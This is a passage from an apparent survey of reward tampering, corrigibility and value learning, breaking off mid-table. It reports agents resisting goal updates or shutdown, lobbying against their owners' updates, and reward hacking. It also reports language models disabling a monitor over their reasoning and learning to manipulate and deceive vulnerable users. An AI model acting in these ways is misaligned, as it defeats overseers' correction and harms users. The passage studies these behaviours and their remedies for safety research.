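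Everitt and colleagues therefore don't recommend one type of agent for every purpose. An agent that foresees changes to its reward function protects it against accidents, while one that ignores them lets the user correct it. The training method may determine which type results, even if nobody intends it. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best action will follow, so it may produce agents that ignore later changes in their behaviour. Some variants of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may produce agents that account for them.

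### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results depend on three assumptions, each of which appears in the diagram as missing arrows.

**The reward function is private.** It affects the world only through the agent's actions, so the diagram has no arrow from Θ_t to any state. This assumption fails if other people or machines can read the function and react to it. An agent might then rewrite its function to convince them that it will cooperate, and their cooperation could benefit the agent even by the standard of its current function.

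**The reward function is uninformative.** It reveals nothing about how the world works that the agent doesn't already know. If this assumption fails, an agent that foresees changes to its reward function may tamper with the function to learn from the user's response. An agent that ignores changes doesn't need this assumption, as long as it plans without expecting to observe later reward functions.

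**The reward function scores only states of the world.** It gives no points for which reward function the agent will have. If it gave one point for every future step at which the agent was still rewarded for rocks, even an agent that ignored how a new reward function would affect its later actions would have a direct reason to stop the user from changing it.

Everitt and colleagues expect that many real systems won't fully satisfy these assumptions. The first assumption is especially doubtful for an agent whose owners announce updates publicly, since people will react to the announcement. They think the assumptions are still useful to know, because designers can then judge how badly one fails in a given case and what would follow.

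### Tampering with what the reward function sees

An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still feed it false information. A self-driving car might find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering. They model it with a node Θ^O_t for the relationship between the state of the world and the observation O_t, on which the reward depends. The path

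A_1 → Θ^O_2 → O_2 → R_2

shows that the agent may gain by changing this relationship.

In the grid example for this problem, the agent sees only four squares above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds it last saw in the goal area. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to do this, because it needs the information too. If they have separate cameras, it can blind the reward function and still see clearly.

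One remedy is to base rewards on the whole history of observations and actions. If some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task, a reward function can reward the agent only while its history matches that rule. In the grid, it would reward only an agent that took one step up, stepped right, then stopped. Everitt and colleagues admit that this is a poor practical solution, because anyone who knew the right actions could program them directly. The construction proves only that a suitable reward function exists. It is still hard to write one that rewards success however the agent achieves it.

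Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that plans with a predictive model summarises its history in a belief state, which might give a probability for each position of the diamond. A fake diamond on the lens changes what the agent sees but needn't change where it believes the real one is. Because the agent can later clear its view, a model has to represent the real diamond's position to predict future observations well.

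Hibbard's proposal requires the reward function to interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent can exploit any errors in that interpretation. It also requires observations that reveal progress on the task at least sometimes, since a belief state can't contain information that was never in the history.

It also matters whether the agent foresees changes to its predictive model. Suppose that the belief state (0.9, 0.1) means 90% confidence that the diamond is on the left, and that an update to the model reverses the order of the two numbers. The same reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent improvements to its model, while one that ignores it doesn't. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent can avoid incentives for both kinds of tampering if it judges the future by its current reward function, applies that function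 to its beliefs, and ignores later changes to both the function and the model. This works only if their assumptions hold and the reward function describes the task well.

Holtman takes a more conventional engineering approach to the same problem. His paperclip maker gets its reward from a sensor that counts paperclips, so it could tamper with the sensor or with the memory in its computing core where the count arrives. He first caps the reward per step at a generous estimate of what the factory could produce, such as 5,000. This limits the total gain from tampering to some amount B. The owners can raise the cap through the input terminal as production grows.

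He then surrounds the sensor and the core with alarms that subtract a multiple of B from the reward if anything enters. With a penalty of 200B, even a plan with a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms has an expected penalty of 2B, which is more than the plan could gain. He also suggests a honeypot, a button that gives the agent more than B and sits inside a less heavily protected zone. An agent that found a way past the alarms would go there first, and pressing the button would stop the agent. The protection depends on the agent predicting the alarms correctly, and very large penalties could lead it to spend resources guarding the zones, perhaps in ways that harm bystanders.

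### Tests with trained agents

Everitt and colleagues left turning their principles into practical algorithms to later work. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built one for agents that learn from a store of past experiences. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the algorithm makes two temporary copies of the agent. It trains one with the new experience and the other without it, then scores both using the agent's current estimate of reward. The agent keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

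In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for rocks from −1 to +10, although the designers still want diamonds. An ordinary agent learns to use the switch. The new method rejects experiences of pushing rocks for the higher reward, because an agent that learned from them would gather fewer diamonds, and diamonds are worth more under its current estimate. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

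The method needs some initial training without any cheating, so that the agent learns what the task is. In one gridworld, 300 training steps were enough in every run, even though most of the agents hadn't yet mastered the task. Without this initial training, the method did no better than the ordinary agent. The method also made training on the robot tasks between 1.8 and 4.2 times slower.

The method's success on one task supports judging beliefs instead of appearances. In the tomato-watering gridworld, the agent should water tomatoes, but if it steps on a bucket, every square looks like a watered tomato. The method prevented cheating only when the researchers scored plans with a model of the tomatoes' true condition, because the illusion would have scored as success under a model that predicted appearances.

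However, Opryshko and colleagues built an agent that protects its current goal. If its initial estimate of reward is wrong, the method can entrench the error. If a user tried to correct the goal by changing the rewards, the agent would apply the same test as it does to a faulty switch, and would reject the correction if it led to worse results by the old standard. The method therefore suits designers who trust the initial goal more than later signals, whereas an input terminal is meant for those who trust later signals more.

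Language models can also earn a high observed reward while performing poorly on the true objective. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of such gridworlds to four models from 2025. In tomato watering, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but only 3.41 by the true count, out of a possible 15 or so. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, earned 5.01 on both. The prompts didn't explain the task, so GPT-5-mini's gap doesn't show that it deliberately went against its designers' intentions to exploit the reward function. In a different gridworld, a model appeared to accept shutdown by walking into a shutdown square, but it had misidentified the square as an object to collect.

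Further reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on other gridworlds in the set, the observed reward rose but the true score stayed flat or fell. The models settled early on a strategy that earned reward and never discovered the safe one.

### What indifference to the signal leaves uncovered

Holtman's safer agent is indifferent to the signal from the input terminal, but the terminal is also a physical object. In the diagram, its atoms belong to X_t, which still affects the reward, so the agent might take the terminal apart for spare parts or melt it down to make paperclips. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap metal that is easier to reach. The owners have to set this up in the real world and rely on the learning system to reproduce it in the planning world.

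The people in the planning world cause a less obvious problem. Their terminal doesn't work, because the simulated agent keeps its old reward function whatever they upload. Holtman explored the consequences in a second version of the car factory. The simulated people upload the function for electric cars, see the factory still making petrol cars, and try again without success. After three steps of this, they conclude that something has broken and attack the factory to destroy the equipment for making petrol cars.

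In the planner's model, the update leads to an attack, so delaying the update also delays the attack. The real agent therefore lobbies against the real update, although its terminal works and nobody would have attacked. In the simulations, it lobbied when L was between 0.4 and 0.8 but not when L was 0.3 or less, or 1 or more. At 1 or more, each step of lobbying postpones the attack by at least a step, so the simulated agent can wait until people are about to attack and then hold them off, and it gains nothing by lobbying earlier. Holtman finds it encouraging that the unwanted incentive disappears in more powerful agents, but the result comes from one toy world with one kind of manipulation.

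Arming the simulated people might deter other planners from a fight, but Holtman warns that it could make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous, because a worse attack in the planning world would give the real agent more reason to prevent the update. It is safer to leave some of the real people's weapons out of the planning world. The terminal's stop button already works like one of these hidden weapons, because the planner predicts that it will have no effect.

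The agent also fails to prepare for updates, a failure Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In another simulation, it has one chance to invest in extra equipment for making petrol cars. Even if that chance comes at the sixth step, just before the people switch to electric cars, the agent spends the whole step on equipment it will never use. It might also dismantle equipment that it doesn't need under its current reward function but would need to follow its owners' next instruction.

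### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Holtman's method requires a planner with a diagram that engineers can edit. *Corrigibility Transformation*, by Rubi Hudson, seeks similar behaviour by changing only the goal, so that it can also apply to agents that learn without an explicit model of the world. Hudson treats shutdown as one kind of goal update. People send updates through designated channels, and every action includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives during that action.

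The construction starts with an ordinary goal G and makes the agent short-sighted. The agent maximises only the immediate reward for its current action, and this reward is a prediction of how much the action will achieve under G in the long run. Being short-sighted doesn't make the agent accept shutdown. In the original stop-button example, the prediction is 9 for disabling the button and 5 for leaving it alone, so the agent would disable it.

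Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse updates at no cost. Leaving the button alone and refusing to shut down is now worth 10 under G, so the agent no longer has reason to spend resources on disabling the button. The final step is to reward each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and to add a small bonus δ for accepting:

R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts, and without δ if it refuses.

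Here Q_G is the predicted long-run value under G. The table applies this to the stop-button example, with δ = 1.

| Action | Original goal, refuse | Original goal, accept | New goal, refuse | New goal, accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 10 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Disable | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Prepare | 9 | 6.5 | 9 | 10 |

Under the new goal, the agent leaves the button alone and accepts a shutdown if one comes. Like a utility-indifferent agent, it doesn't save its work first.

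Hudson proved that the method works for any goal that assigns no direct value to which goal the agent has, the same restriction that Everitt and colleagues place on reward functions. If the effects of an action also don't depend on the goal inside the agent, the new goal does as well by the standard of G as the original would have, up to the first request for an update. The agent gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with the reward would come too late to help. The proof doesn't cover cases where the agent can block updates without losing anything, and Hudson advises designers to make sure that the agent always loses something by disrupting a channel.

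An extension covers agents that build other agents. It lets the agent also refuse updates on behalf of the agents it builds, and subtracts a large penalty for creating one that would resist correction. This assumes that designers can list the actions that create such agents, a task Hudson leaves for later work.

In one experiment, small neural networks had to reach a target by crossing two squares, each of which had a 90% chance of shutting them down. Only one square was a designated shutdown channel. The agent could disable either square by pressing a button, but was meant to disable only the other one. When both squares were active, agents with the transformed goal accepted a designated shutdown in 89% of 64 runs, about as often as a request arrived. Ordinary agents did so in 6%. Agents that had to accept every request pressed the button that blocked requests in 62.5% of runs, so forcing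 them to comply had mostly changed how they resisted.

Another experiment tested a change of goal instead of a shutdown. The agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, but picking certain supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make them collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents accepted the update in 5% of test episodes, and agents with the transformed goal accepted it in 98%. Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit and collected less ripe fruit as a result. Agents given a large bonus for updates also accepted them at a high rate, but they often ignored ripe fruit next to them to look for an update.

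Hudson's test with language models is less convincing. Three models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and blocked their code if it detected an intent to cheat. With the plain goal of passing without getting caught, the models disabled the monitor in 73% of cases when given the option. With the transformed goal, they did so in 1% and almost never tried to disguise their reasoning. But they received the new goal through a prompt rather than training. The prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result may show only that they followed an explicit instruction.

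Accepting updates doesn't undo harm that occurs before people notice a problem. It also makes the update channel more valuable to anyone who wants to misuse the agent. Hudson warns that someone could replace a broadly beneficial goal with one that serves private interests, and says designers need to decide who may send updates and which changes they may make.

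## Learning human values without steering what is learned

An input terminal leaves people to notice each mistake in the reward function and write the correction themselves. A value-learning agent takes over part of this work by inferring the reward function from what people say and do. But if it acts while it is still learning, its actions can affect the evidence. Its diagram then contains the path

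action → human response → learned reward function → reward,

and the agent may gain by drawing out the responses that lead to an easy goal.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mentions an algorithm that has to ask a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly. The algorithm can gain by telling the user the password. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports comparable behaviour in language models trained to get good feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

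Unlike those models, which treated feedback as the reward itself, a value learner treats it as evidence about the right reward function. This helps only if the agent cannot choose what the evidence will show.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the reward function that parent names. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, so the banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1. The child wants as much reward as possible from whichever function it ends up with. There are three cases to compare:

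- The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career. Asking either of them reveals a fact that the child cannot change.
- Each parent is equally likely to favour either career, independently of the other. The child cannot raise the odds of hearing "banker", but if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent settles the career.
- The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this. The child picks its own reward function by picking a parent.

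Learning is uninfluenceable when the parents agree. For the formal definition, let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let μ be the environment, which determines how the world responds to each action. After history h, the learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ), linking environments to reward functions, such that for every history

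P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but the environment alone settles the reward function.

No such rule exists when the parents answer independently. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of the banker function, so the rule would have to give that function a probability of 1. But a child who asks the father becomes certain of the doctor function, so the rule would also have to give the banker function a probability of 0.

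A weaker property is unriggability, which a process has if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might produce is the same whatever policy the agent follows. With independent parents, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable even though the child can influence it. When the child knows that the parents disagree, the process is riggable, because asking the mother gives the banker function and asking the father gives the doctor function.

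An agent can still abuse a process that it can influence but not rig. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. With or without this swap, the goal is equally likely to be white's victory or black's, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

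Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also proved a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent over a larger set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history and therefore the same best behaviour. With independent parents, the equivalent process uses 3/2 of the banker function minus 1/2 of the doctor function if both parents would say "banker", and half of each function if they would disagree. After the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, and their average is the banker function.

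Nobody would choose that mixture as a career goal. An uninfluenceable learning process can therefore still learn the wrong goal, so designers also have to make sure that the rule linking environments to reward functions is the one people intend.

### Worse under every reward function

Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. In a variant of the example where the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother loses the child one point under either reward function.

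| Parent asked | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function | Function learned | Score that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is one point better under both functions. The child still asks the mother, because it judges each choice by the function that results from it, and 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

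They proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this, and that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent do it. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others but keeps the structure of the process. A riggable process may therefore look harmless with its current candidates and fail badly with different ones.

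### Wristbands and identity checks

Armstrong and O'Rourke's concert robot, which gives out wristbands at the door and later sells drinks, has the same problem. Its reward for selling drinks depends on who is wearing a wristband, and the robot decides who gets one. Half the people are adults. In two cases out of three, the robot can tell by sight whether someone is an adult. A human checks 1% of people and corrects any mistakes.

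If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, it is wrong about a third of them. The human catches one mistake in a hundred, so the robot loses an average of 1/300 per person in penalties. Half the people have wristbands, and each of them earns the robot 1 at the bar. The total is

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300.

If it gives a wristband to everyone, half of the wristbands are mistakes and the human catches one person in 200. The robot loses 1 for that person and sells no drink. Everyone else earns it 1, so the total is

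199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

Besides the corrective reward for planned switches, another remedy is what Armstrong and O'Rourke call a policy counterfactual, which changes the condition for the drink reward. The robot now earns 1 for serving someone who *would have* a wristband if the robot always checked identity, and loses 1 for serving anyone else. Adults would have one and minors would not, whatever the robot actually did at the door. In the diagram, an arrow from the person's age to the drink reward replaces the arrow from the wristband, and the robot cannot change anyone's age.

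The robot does not see ages, so it serves people who are more likely than not to be adults, given everything it has observed. Working through the same probabilities gives these totals:

| Who gets a wristband | Drink reward depends on the wristband | Drink reward depends on what an identity check would have led to |
|---|---|---|
| People who look old enough | 149/300 | 50/300 |
| Everyone | 297/300 | 49/300 |

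Extra wristbands no longer bring extra sales, because the robot won't serve people who look too young, even with a wristband. They also lead to more penalties, and the robot loses an occasional sale because a human correction at the door would have revealed that someone was older than they looked.

The default policy in the counterfactual doesn't have to be a good one, because the robot doesn't have to carry it out. A robot that actually checked everyone's identity, at the door and again at the bar, would average −1 under the original rewards.

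Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that this method is unsuitable if people are meant to control the robot with the wristbands. If a manager took the wristband from an adult who had drunk too much, the robot would keep serving him, because an identity check would have given him a wristband. For such cases they recommend basing the reward on the human spot checks instead, so that the robot still responds to the actual wristband.

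### Two diagrams that put the reward function out of reach

Everitt and colleagues describe two general ways to make learning uninfluenceable. In direct learning, a hidden node Θ_* represents what people want. It has arrows to every reward and to the evidence that people provide, such as ratings, instructions or their own behaviour. The agent's actions may affect the evidence, but no arrow enters Θ_*. Evidence D_2 can affect the rewards only by changing what the agent does next, as in the path

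A_1 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

The agent's only reason to influence the evidence is therefore to make it more informative about Θ_*. This holds only if three arrows are absent from the diagram, much as with agents that use the current reward function. The evidence must not itself affect the state of the world, people's values must carry no information about how the world works, and the rewards must not depend on the evidence.

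The best-known version of direct learning is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot. At each step both act and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, their two actions and a fixed parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, so if it learns that she wants coffee, it should fetch coffee for her rather than start to want coffee itself.

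Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, she can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. With θ = 0.52, two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth 1, so if she were alone she would make two paperclips. The robot would take this as a sign that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. A robot that assumes people always act as if they were alone therefore has the wrong model of someone who is trying to teach it.

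The counterfactual method keeps an implemented reward function that people can update, but rewards the agent according to the version people would have given it if a fixed safe policy had been followed. Its diagram is a twin network. In the actual half, the agent acts and produces states. In the hypothetical half, the safe policy acts and people update the reward function in response. The rewards depend on the actual states and the hypothetical reward function, so nothing the agent does can change the function used to evaluate it.

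Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own. An agent told to maximise the function that would have been there if nobody had switched it on gains nothing by writing one. For any learning process and safe policy π_safe, they define the rule

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π_safe, μ) P(R | h),

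which is the kind of fixed link from environments to reward functions that an uninfluenceable process needs.

They tested the construction on a gridworld version of the career example. Money is worth 10 under the banker function, a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and every move subtracts 0.1. The father is closer than the mother. An agent that asks neither parent gives each function a weight of one half. Under the safe policy, the agent walks straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

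| What the parents would say | Ordinary learner | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Either, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her | 5.0 |

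When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner can predict their answer and avoids hearing it. As long as it hasn't asked, it counts half of the banker's 10 and expects 4.9. When the mother would say "banker", it walks over to ask even though it already knows the answer, because banking counts in full only after it hears the answer.

With either remedy, an agent that is unsure what people want, or would have wanted, can plan for several possible reward functions at once instead of planning as if its current one will last. Everitt and colleagues suggest that this may make it more careful about side effects.

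### Getting people wrong

Direct learning depends heavily on the assumed link between values and behaviour, which statisticians call the likelihood. Neither Θ_* nor the resulting reward is ever observable, so the agent cannot learn this link from data and designers have to supply it. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of a person taking an action rises exponentially with its value to them. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not describe evidence the agent has tampered with. A frightened or deceived person may not act even roughly in line with her values.

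The likelihood can also fail when the robot is honest and the person is sensible. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a small tower. The person wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot assumes that she places blocks as she would alone. If she wants A, her only good move is to add a block at the side. If she wants B, both moves are equally good, so the robot expects each half the time.

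Let b be the robot's initial belief that she wants A. After she places a block at the side, its belief is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b was 0.2, the new belief is 1/3. The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. She could not have prevented this by putting her own block on top, since that would be a mistake for shape A and would make the robot certain of B. Whenever b starts below 1/3, no move she makes can get her shape A, however rational the robot believes her to be.

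Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot assume that the person chooses with its reaction in mind. Someone who wants B does better to place her block on top, because this leaves no doubt about her goal. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean A, whatever it believed before. They proved that, for perfectly rational players, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible joint behaviour in games where each goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward.

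Critics object that this approach makes the robot more sensitive to errors in its model of the person, who may not be signalling. The reply is that the robot also becomes more responsive to what she does, which gives her more control over the result. The block example supports both claims. A person who wants B but casually starts at the side will now get A, whereas the literal-minded robot with b = 0.2 would have correctly guessed B. But she can learn to signal, while someone who wants A cannot get it from the literal-minded robot whatever she does.

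A better model of people is another defence. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared eight models of how people build houses in the game Minecraft, using recordings of five players. Models that assumed people maximise reward predicted the players' actions poorly. One had built 79% of a house after three minutes, while real players had built 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. Combining imitation with planning came close to the players on both measures and generally produced the most helpful assistants.

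The counterfactual method largely avoids the problem because people's updates to an implemented reward function are observable. The agent can learn from experience how those updates depend on the circumstances, and so predict what people would have done under the safe policy. The prediction is reliable only if people respond by the same causal mechanisms in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

### The safe policy and the corrections it misses

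The counterfactual method needs a safe policy instead of a likelihood. This policy should influence people as little as possible but still let them say what they want. In the gridworld, the choice of safe policy determined whose answer the method treated as correct. If the policy had walked to the father, it would have been the father's. In the rocks and diamonds example, Everitt and colleagues use a safe policy that goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes updates can then predict that the user would have chosen diamonds, and gathers them without asking.

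The choice is harder if people only discover what they want by watching the agent work. In Holtman's example, the owners rewarded smiles and added a rule against drugs after the agent began to drug people. If the agent had followed a safe policy that drugs nobody, they might never have thought of the rule. The hypothetical reward function would then still count every smile, and the agent could ignore the real correction. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the general weakness that the agent may disregard an update people would not have made under the safe policy.

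Direct learning can also miss corrections, because an agent will not learn from an update it judges uninformative. This is an advantage if the update really is a mistake, as with Milli and colleagues' robots that disobey bad orders, but an agent with a wrong likelihood can dismiss a correction it badly needs.

The defence combines value learning with the input-terminal approach. People can still replace the learning process itself, but the agent plans as if the current process will never change, so it has no reason to resist a replacement. If the learning starts to go wrong, people can install a process that always returns the current reward function, and then make corrections by hand.

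This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' warning that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They conclude that designers must settle a great deal rigorously in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The combined design accepts that the agent could rig the whole process, and relies on the agent ignoring that possibility when it plans. It therefore has the same gaps as the input terminal. For example, the agent has no reason to protect the means people would use to replace the learning process.

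### The cost of computing the answer

Both remedies can require a lot of computation. An agent that is unsure of its goal has to consider how each action would affect both what it learns and what it achieves. Finding the best joint policy for two players with private information is extremely hard in general, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that CIRL is exponentially easier, because θ is the only private information. The game can be reduced to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see θ, with one hidden state for each combination of a world state and a value of θ. Such problems are still difficult, and studies before 2025 used fewer than 20 possible goals.

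Laidlaw and colleagues raised that number to more than 10^400. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct block and -1 for each incorrect one. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, hardly helped the player. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

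Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next move, and chooses actions by using those predictions to search through possible sequences. With a simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with at most 7% for versions of PPO. The player took 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair finished more of the house than the player did alone.

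The assistant also worked with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Participants were impressed that the first assistant learned from corrections. For example, if it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

To reduce noise in training, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding a PPO assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the player from placing blocks so that it can place them instead.

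The counterfactual method has no comparable demonstration. The gridworld experiment by Armstrong and colleagues had only 36 states, and its safe policy was three moves long. In a realistic setting, the agent would have to predict a long history that never happens, including how people would have reacted at each stage.

### Information by unwelcome means

Neither remedy removes the incentive to gather information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about her preferences. Under uninfluenceable learning, the agent cannot gain by steering her towards a particular answer, but it can still gain by getting the true answer sooner.

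They argue that designers usually want this incentive because it leads the agent to find out more about its task. Direct learning also offers some protection. If the user hates being interrogated, doing so lowers the true reward, so an agent that considers this likely will ask politely or wait. But this protection depends on the agent's prior. If the agent starts out giving too little weight to her privacy, it may invade that privacy in the process of learning how much she values it.

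### User feedback and values that change

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models with assistance games instead of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each chat is a game whose moves are messages. Designers first collect descriptions of many tasks. One language model then plays a user with one of these tasks, and the assistant tries to help without seeing the description. Another model reads the description and judges whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judge.

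An assistant that fools the simulated user would still get a low reward from the judge, so it has less reason to deceive. It also has a reason to ask questions when the task is unclear and to look for bugs the user hasn't noticed. The scheme is direct learning with a known answer, since the designers choose each task and can score the result against it. However, the simulated user may not behave like a real one, and the assistant might learn to fool the judge instead.

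Existing feedback data also mix up different influences. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines records in which users write a prompt and choose between two responses. A user's own objective influences both the prompt and the choice. If users who care most about helpfulness tend to ask one kind of question, and users who care most about harmlessness another, a model trained on the records may not be able to predict what either group would prefer on the other's questions. The paper treats this as a question about an intervention, and uses a dataset with added labels that score the same texts by both objectives. This is another case of the likelihood problem, but here added labels can supply part of the missing evidence.

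Direct learning and CIRL both assume that what people want stays fixed while the agent learns it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) drops this assumption by extending the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change over time and the AI system can influence the change. The same event may then be good by the person's earlier values and bad by her later ones. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the agent's action to Θ_*, so the argument that direct learning cannot tamper with the reward function no longer applies. The paper shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence in such settings.

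A counterfactual baseline can still help here by providing a comparison for the changed values. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that maximises immediate enjoyment by showing ever shorter and faster content, which may shorten its users' attention spans. The paper proposes comparing how a person's preferences develop under the system's policy with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, which in some contexts means minimal intervention. It sets one limit on the total shift over a period and another on the shift in any single step.

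Unlike the counterfactual reward function, these limits allow for natural changes in people's preferences, including changes through contact with the system. But they cap the agent's influence without removing its incentive to use that influence. A recommender that earns more from users with short attention spans would still gain by shortening users' attention spans as far as the limits allow.

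## Removing single routes of influence from the objective

Designers can exclude the route through users' preferences from a recommender's objective, instead of limiting how far the recommender may shift those preferences. The recommender is then not rewarded for effects that come through changed preferences, but is still rewarded for everything else. The predicted-clicks recommender was an early example, with one decision and one rerouted arrow in its influence diagram. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended the idea to agents that act repeatedly.

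### Delicate parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world's state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. A user's political opinions are an example, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them. The program that calculates the reward can also be delicate. Designers may know how they want it to work but be unable to enforce this, because an agent that alters the program may also remove the penalty for altering it. A market price can be delicate for legal reasons, since a trading agent that deliberately moves it may be committing market manipulation.

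Leaving opinions out of the reward function does not protect them, as the clicks example showed. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each state of a Markov decision process into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, and change how the agent values the effects of its actions.

### The path-specific objective

The method builds on path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. If an agent takes action a instead of a default action ā, the total effect on utility is the difference in utility between the two actions. To get a path-specific effect, one chooses which arrows in the diagram can transmit the change. Variables respond to a along those arrows, while every other arrow transmits the value that the variable at its start would have had under ā.

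To protect Z, the designers cut the arrows that run into later delicate states from the agent's actions and from the robust state. Apart from a constant, the objective is then

E[U_{a, Z_ā}],

the expected utility of taking action a while Z develops as it would have under ā. This is the kind of nested counterfactual that defines an instrumental control incentive, but here the agent maximises it. The calculation has four steps:

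1. Choose the default action, and a policy that predicts how the agent will act later.
2. Simulate the world under the default action and record the values of Z.
3. Simulate it again for each candidate action with the same background chance. Force Z to take the recorded values, and let everything else respond.
4. Pick the action with the highest average utility.

Holtman gives a test case in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A website suggests five posts, one at a time, and users leave if they don't click on a suggestion. Users click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas 40% of the time, but anyone who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after that. Suppose the system must choose between five cat posts and five panda posts, with cats as the default.

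| Series | Expected clicks, ordinary objective | Expected clicks, path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
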